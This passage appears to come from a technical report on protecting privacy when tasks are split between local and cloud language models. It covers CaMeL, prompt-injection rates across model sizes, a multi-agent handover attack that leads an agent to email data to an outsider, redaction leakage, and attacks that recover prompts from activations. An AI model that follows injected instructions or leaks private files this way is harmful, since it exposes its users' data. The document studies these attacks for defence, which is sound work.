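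The third row comes closest to keeping the goal from the provider, but it exposes all the private text, and the questions still hint at the goal. If a company asks a cloud reader for the notice period in each of 40 employment contracts, the provider can guess that the company may be planning redundancies. This arrangement also gives planning, the harder job, to the weaker local model. Using two providers exposes both the goal and the documents, and works only if the providers keep their records apart.

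CaMeL's labels could also protect privacy directly. If a patient's file is labelled as readable only by the doctor, a rule could block any message to a cloud model that contains something derived from the file. This rule would cover the whole file, whereas Hybrid Compute's gate has to recognise each private item and misses some. The rule would also block harmless facts from the file, even those the cloud model needs. None of these tests of CaMeL covered this use.

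Such a rule would need more reliable labels than CaMeL has now. Garby and colleagues found that a secret can affect a value without changing that value's label. Suppose a program first marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark if the account balance is below a limit. If the balance isn't below the limit, the second step doesn't run, so CaMeL never labels the mark as secret. The program can then email the mark, which reveals that the balance is at or above the limit.

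Failed programs can reveal information too. When a program fails, CaMeL sends the planner the error, with some details removed, and the planner writes another program. If a secret determines whether the program fails, each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about it, and 20 answers are enough to identify one number among a million. A dishonest provider could write programs to exploit this, though an honest-but-curious one would not.

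### Are small models easier to mislead?

A reader that runs on a laptop will probably be a small model. The evidence on whether small models are easier to mislead is mixed. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions online and had 13 models summarise web pages containing them. Small models followed the instructions in 4.2% of trials and large ones in 1.2%. The rate for small models rose to 8.0% when they received the page as plain text, without the markup that shows which parts are hidden comments. Small models also rarely warned that the page contained an instruction.

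*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found a much larger difference among the smallest models. Four models with fewer than two billion parameters were misled by between 31% and 71% of 94 hostile prompts, while six models with three to seven billion were misled by none. But the researchers gave the prompts to the models directly instead of hiding them in documents, so the result doesn't show that the larger models can safely read a stranger's email.

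Other studies found no steady improvement with model size. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on a Qwen-2.5 model with seven billion parameters and 42.5% of the time on one with 14 billion. They succeeded only 27.1% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, which is close in size to the smaller Qwen model and did the ordinary task about as well. A model's training may therefore matter more than its size.

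Larger models are sometimes more vulnerable to attacks than smaller ones. *INFUSE* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 but only 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested models that rank documents by relevance and found that the larger ones were usually easier to manipulate. The exceptions included the smallest Qwen-3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, against which one kind of attack succeeded 99.9% of the time.

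A low attack success rate can also mean that a model is too weak to do what the attacker wants. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, only 2.1% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite succeeded, far fewer than on GPT-4.1, but the model also completed only 27.8% of its ordinary tasks. A model needs much more skill to find a file, copy part of it and email it to someone than to return a false address or ignore a paragraph, so these results may underestimate how easily an attacker can make a weak reader give a wrong answer.

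Very small models therefore appear to be a poor choice for reading untrusted text. Above about three billion parameters, size is not a reliable guide, so a user would have to test the particular model. Even a low failure rate may be too high, because an attacker can keep trying. At the rates Khodayari and colleagues measured, 20 independent attempts would have about a 58% chance of misleading a small model at least once, and about a 21% chance for a large one.

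### When the misled model holds the private files

In CaMeL, the model that reads the documents can be misled into returning a false answer, but it has no tools to send anything. In most of the systems that split tasks for privacy, the local model can do more. PAPILLON's local model writes the message that goes to the cloud, so if the user's request includes an email from a stranger, that email could influence what the message reveals. MinionS sends the local model's answers, explanations and citations to the cloud planner as free text. A hostile passage could make the local model quote too much, or reach the planner itself and affect the next round of questions. None of the studies of these systems reports testing such an attack.

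If an agent uses one local model to read incoming documents, access the user's files and email account, and decide what to send, it combines everything that Willison's pattern keeps apart. Removing names from its outgoing messages would not prevent it from sending a confidential plan to the wrong person. A safer design would use two local models, or two separate conversations with the same model, so that the one that reads strangers' text cannot use tools. This would require no extra hardware. However, the local planner would have to write good programs, and weaker models lose more of their usefulness under CaMeL.

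Protecting each model separately is not enough if they exchange text. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this using three agents, each with its own planner and reader. The user asked the agents to send a summary of some job applications to a colleague, Julie. A hostile line in the database passed through the first two agents as data. The agent in charge then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted. The messaging agent sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to an outsider. Every attack that got past CaMeL in their main test exploited this kind of handover.

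The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent one channel for instructions and another for data. The software rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool, and the data keeps its labels as it moves. No attack in the test succeeded against this version, and it reduced the success rate on the maintenance tasks by only another 3.2 points on average.

A system that divides work between a local and a cloud model has the same kind of handover whenever the cloud model replies. Even if the provider is honest, its model may have read a hostile web page while preparing the answer. In PAPILLON, the local model reads this answer alongside the user's original request, which contains all the private details. The worst likely result there is a bad email, because the local model only writes text for the user. If the local model can also act, its software should treat the cloud model's reply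 as untrusted data.

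## LLM-Redactor: rewriting compared with splitting or encrypting the computation

Nearly every system described so far changes the text that the cloud model receives. A user could instead send the whole request in a form that the provider's staff cannot read, by splitting the computation, encrypting it or running it on sealed hardware. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, April 2026) compares eight methods, including some of each kind. The usefulness and cost ratings in this table come from the paper.

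| Method | What the provider receives | Usefulness | Cost | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local answering | Nothing | Limited by the local model | None | 1.7–2.6 seconds |
| Redaction | Text with labels in place of the details that software found | High | Low | 0.01–0.03 seconds |
| Rephrasing | Text that a local model has rewritten, as in PAPILLON | Medium | Low | 1.7–2.5 seconds, including redaction |
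| Word noise | Text with a few words swapped at random | Reduced | Low | Under 0.001 seconds |
| Secure hardware | The full text, inside a sealed part of its machine | Full | High | Under 0.1 seconds for the security check |
| Split inference | Internal numbers from the model's first layers | Full | Medium | Not measured |
| Multi-party computation | Shares of the text, on separate servers | Full | High | 0.2 seconds plus 0.05 per token, simulated, for the first step only |
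| Homomorphic encryption | Encrypted text | Full | Prohibitive | About 5 seconds, simulated, for one yes-or-no decision |

The researchers fully tested only the first four methods. For secure hardware, they wrote the software that checks the provider's machine but did not run a language model on such hardware. Their split-inference program sent random numbers in place of real ones, and they simulated the two cryptographic methods with preset timings. The delay for local answering is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives it as about 0.3 seconds.

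### What the text-based methods leaked

The test data contained 1,300 invented requests, generated from 64 templates, with 4,014 marked private items. The requests were 500 texts with personal details, 300 configuration files and similar texts with passwords and keys, 200 texts that imply who someone is without naming them, and 300 pieces of company code and logs. An item counted as leaked if all of it, or at least four consecutive characters of it, appeared in the outgoing text.

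In the test of local answering, a small model sorted the requests. Simple ones stayed on the device and complex ones went to the cloud unchanged.

| Method | Personal details | Passwords and keys | Implied identity | Company code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local answering where possible | 6.3% | 24.2% | 46.8% | 59.9% |
| Redaction | 15.3% | 31.8% | 95.0% | 58.5% |
| Redaction and rephrasing | 13.9% | 31.6% | 94.1% | 55.8% |
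| Redaction and word noise | 17.6% | 30.3% | 95.0% | 51.7% |
| Local answering, redaction and rephrasing | 0.6% | 6.4% | 43.6% | 31.3% |

The combination in the last row did well mainly because it sent so few requests to the cloud. The sorting model kept on the device 94% of the requests with personal details, but only 38% of the code requests. In the requests sent to the cloud, about 10% of the personal details (0.6 ÷ 6.3), 52% of the code items and 93% of the clues to someone's identity still leaked. Agyemang and colleagues did not measure how well the local model answered the requests kept on the device. Real requests are also more varied than templates, so a real user might keep far fewer on the device.

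Redaction made answers worse. A small model answered some of the requests with and without redaction, and a judge preferred the answer to the unredacted request 75–80% of the time. LLM-Redactor describes this loss in quality as modest, but the test doesn't show how much worse the answers to redacted requests were, and it covered at most 50 requests of each kind. Some leaks were easy to fix. The detector at first missed 79.8% of employee numbers, and adding one pattern for their format reduced this to zero.

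Implied identity was much harder to protect. One template refers to a company's finance chief whose wife works at a competitor, and rephrasing turns this into something like a senior executive whose spouse works at a competitor. A judge model decided that 19 of 20 such texts still identified the person after redaction, and that all 20 did after rephrasing. The judge was given the list of private items, so its task was much easier than a stranger's. Still, the relationships between people remained in the text, and removing them would often have made the request pointless.

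### Swapping words at random

Word noise comes from *differential privacy*, a mathematical way of limiting how much an output reveals about any one piece of the input. The program replaces each eligible word with one of similar meaning, with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^ε).

A smaller ε means more noise. The study usually set ε to 4. Since e⁴ is about 54.6, the chance *p* that the program replaces any given eligible word is 1 ÷ 55.6, or about 1.8%. In a request with 200 eligible words, it would change three or four on average. If a word had only one possible substitute, and both were equally likely beforehand, the odds would be about 55 to 1 that the word on the page was the original.

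The noise therefore adds slight doubt about single words. It does not protect a fact that several words support, and it leaves the purpose of a request clear, because the substitutes mean nearly the same thing. If Marta's "debt" became a "loan", the provider would still know that she could not pay. Adding noise to redaction reduced leakage from code but appeared to increase leakage of personal details. Swapping words can't restore a name that redaction has removed, so the increase probably came from differences between test runs.

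Stronger noise doesn't solve the problem. At ε = 2, the program replaces 11.9% of eligible words. In a test with simpler redaction that could not detect names, this lowered the share of items that leaked word for word from 60.0% to 49.3%. The share that leaked in whole or in part fell only from 81.2% to 80.1%.

### Split inference and recovered prompts

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a set of numbers, called *activations*, that passes to the next layer. In *split inference*, the user's device runs the first few layers and sends only the resulting activations to the provider, which runs the rest. The answer is the same as if the device had run the whole model, but the device needs much less computing power. However, the provider has to give users part of its model, which a company with a closed model may not want to do.

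*LLM-Redactor* lists split inference as having 0% leakage because no readable words leave the device. But the activations it sends are not encrypted, and several experiments have turned activations back into text.

Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, tested an honest-but-curious provider that knows the whole model, including the layers on the user's device. The provider searches for a text that would produce the activations it received. With five layers on the device, this search recovered more than 98% of the tokens in nearly all tests, on models with up to 30 billion parameters. On a model with eight billion parameters, it took about seven minutes per prompt on one consumer graphics card. Earlier work helps explain this success. It proved that different texts almost always produce different activations, so the activations contain enough information to identify the prompt.

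Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, studied attackers with less information, in networks where several participants' computers each run some of the layers. An attacker running one set of layers, with unlimited test prompts, recovered more than 90% of another user's prompt. With few test prompts and no sample texts, accuracy was still typically above 50%. The activations at each position depend mostly on the word at that position, so an attacker can recover words one by one, and one mistake rarely causes others.

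If the device also runs the last layers, the provider never produces the words of the answer. *From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) showed that the provider could still recover both the prompt and the answer. The attack scored between 0.80 and 0.99 out of 1 on financial, medical and general text, even though the user had retrained the model privately.

Simple defences against these attacks are weak. Fan and Wang found that random noise strong enough to prevent recovery also ruined the model's answers. Running more layers locally helped somewhat, cutting recovery from 99% of tokens with two local layers to 70% with seven on a small model with half the activations set to zero. They also designed noise that targets the directions in which a small change most disrupts recovery. In one example, it turned the recovered prompt into gibberish while the model still gave a sensible answer.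 Gu and colleagues instead retrain the local layers so that their activations contain less about the prompt. Both defences worked in their designers' tests, but neither is proven to withstand better attacks.

### Computing on shares and on encrypted text

Cryptography can provide such a proof. In *multi-party computation*, several servers hold secret shares of the input and compute on them without combining them. In the earlier example, the secret was 42 and its shares were 77 and 65, with arithmetic wrapping round at 100. To triple the secret, one server computes 3 × 77 = 231 and keeps 31, and the other computes 3 × 65 = 195 and keeps 95. The user adds 31 and 95 to get 126, which wraps round to 26. This matches 3 × 42, which is also 126, and neither server has learned the secret.

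Servers can do this kind of step separately, but for others, such as finding the larger of two secret numbers, they have to exchange messages. A language model requires a vast number of steps of the second kind. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a system that takes about five minutes per token on a model with seven billion parameters. At that speed, an answer of 100 tokens, or about 75 words, would take more than eight hours. In another system, the computers had to exchange about 285 gigabytes of data.

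The method also fails if the servers pool their shares. Agyemang and colleagues' simulation uses shares only for the first step, in which the model looks up each token's embedding. It then combines the results and runs the remaining layers on ordinary activations. A real system built this way would be open to the same attacks as split inference.

*Homomorphic encryption* needs only one server. The user encrypts the request, the provider computes on it without decrypting it, and the user decrypts the result. SealCall used this method to compare an action with unsafe examples in a fraction of a second, but running a language model takes far more computation. *LLM-Redactor* gives a slowdown of 10,000 to 100,000 times for full language models. At that rate, an answer that normally takes five seconds would take about 14 hours to nearly six days.

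Agyemang and colleagues say that the speed of homomorphic encryption doubles about every year, and expect it to become practical for models with seven billion parameters in five to ten years. Ten doublings would make it 1,024 times faster, but still roughly 10 to 100 times slower than ordinary computing. Their estimate therefore assumes either faster progress or users who accept slower responses. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for running models on secure hardware, also describes the overhead of cryptographic methods as impractical for large language models.

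If they were fast enough, these methods would protect much more than rewriting does. They would hide the names, the context and the operation, and the user would not have to decide which details were sensitive. The provider would still know who sent a request and when.

### How secure hardware works

Encryption normally protects data in storage and in transit, but a model usually processes a prompt as readable text in the machine's memory (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Secure hardware protects the prompt during processing too. The processor sets aside an area, called a *trusted execution environment*, that other software on the machine, including the operating system, cannot read. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* calls this approach confidential computing, following an industry group's definition.

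The user also needs evidence that the machine really works this way. The process that provides it is called *remote attestation*:

1. The user's software sends the machine a new random number.
2. The hardware calculates a short fingerprint of the program in the sealed area. It signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key that the chip protects.
3. The user's software checks the signature with a public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects.
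4. If both are right, it sends the request in encrypted form, and only the program in the sealed area can decrypt it.

The random number prevents a dishonest operator from reusing an old signature.

Duddu and He cite tests in which models ran less than 7% slower on secure hardware than on unprotected machines. *LLM-Redactor* nevertheless rates the cost of this hardware as high, because a user needs specialised infrastructure.

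Apple, Google and Meta already run versions of it in production, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*. In June 2026, Sakura Internet and Acompany ran a model on Nvidia H200 chips in a Japanese data centre while hiding the data from the centre's operators, as クラウド Watch's *さくらインターネットとAcompany、ソブリンAIの実現に向け国内データセンターのGPU環境を利用したAI処理の検証に成功* (2026) reports. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, announced in September that it could hide customers' data from itself and from cloud operators.

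OpenAI presented a similar service, Private Inference, on 29 September (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). It began testing the service with a small group of customers in November and had not announced a price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026).

### What can still get out

A signature proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. A sealed program could still save every prompt and send it elsewhere. Somebody has to read the program to confirm that it doesn't, and check that its fingerprint matches. Cohere plans to publish its software so that outside auditors can do this. Every update changes the fingerprint, so the review has to be repeated each time. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's team for this technology, lists software updates among the open problems.

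Even if nobody can read the machine's memory, its behaviour can also reveal what is inside, through clues known as *side channels*. Duddu and He measured one in a system that answers questions from a private database. An observer saw only which records the system opened. When it opened just the most relevant ones, in 63% of cases the observer identified a record that held the answer. When it read every record for every question, this fell to 5%, but the system became much slower, and with 80 records the extra work was about 26 times that of an ordinary search. Duddu and He did not test other attacks on the hardware. *LLM-Redactor* warns that secure hardware does not protect against side channels or against tampering while the chips are being made and delivered.

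A model in a sealed area can also leak secrets through its answers. Duddu and He gave models a private document and let other people ask questions about it. Unprotected models repeated private details word for word in 57% to 100% of their answers to questions designed to extract them. Special training and a second model that checked each answer reduced this to about 1%, though the check took 8.6 seconds. These figures count only details that Presidio had found in the documents, so the real leakage could be higher. Leakage matters most when several people share a system, because a user who asks about their own file sees only their own secrets.

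### Whether task splitting is still necessary

Secure hardware makes many of the compromises in task splitting look unnecessary. The doctor could send the strongest model all 300 pages of the patient's records. A small local model would not have to choose what to reveal, and nobody would have to put the real details back into the answer. The provider's staff would see neither the records nor the purpose of the request, which rewriting rarely hides. Agyemang and colleagues recommend secure hardware when a text implies someone's identity, because their rewriting methods could not remove that implied identity.

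Secure hardware would also suit work like Buckmaster and Alpöge's, where they needed help with the secret idea itself. It is the only one of the eight methods that could have given them a strong model's help at a practical speed without showing the provider their idea. It could also have given them evidence that the program did not save their drafts for training, provided somebody had inspected the program.

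The main objection is that users must trust the chip makers. An attacker who obtained a chip's secret key could make an ordinary computer pass the test in step 3. Anyone can read a rewritten request before sending it, but few users can inspect a processor. But the chip makers are separate companies from the AI provider, so a dishonest provider would usually need their help or a flaw in their chips to cheat.

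A second objection to secure hardware is that the model still receives everything. *LLM-Redactor*'s tables list its leakage as 100%, because the full text reaches the provider's machine and only the hardware's isolation protects it. If that isolation fails, the provider has the whole file. The isolation also doesn't cover what an agent sends outside it, such as web searches that go to other companies. The agent also needs defences such as CaMeL against hostile documents as much as any other agent does.

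Providers also want to detect misuse, which requires some program to examine the requests. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing hides the text from staff, but customers have to trust that program too. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company also retains images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that people can review and report them.

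Users can combine the two approaches by redacting a request before sending it to secure hardware. In *LLM-Redactor*'s test data, if the hardware's protection failed, 15.3% of the personal details would be exposed instead of all of them. Redaction would add almost no delay, but it would make the answers worse. It would also leave 95% of the clues to someone's identity in the text.
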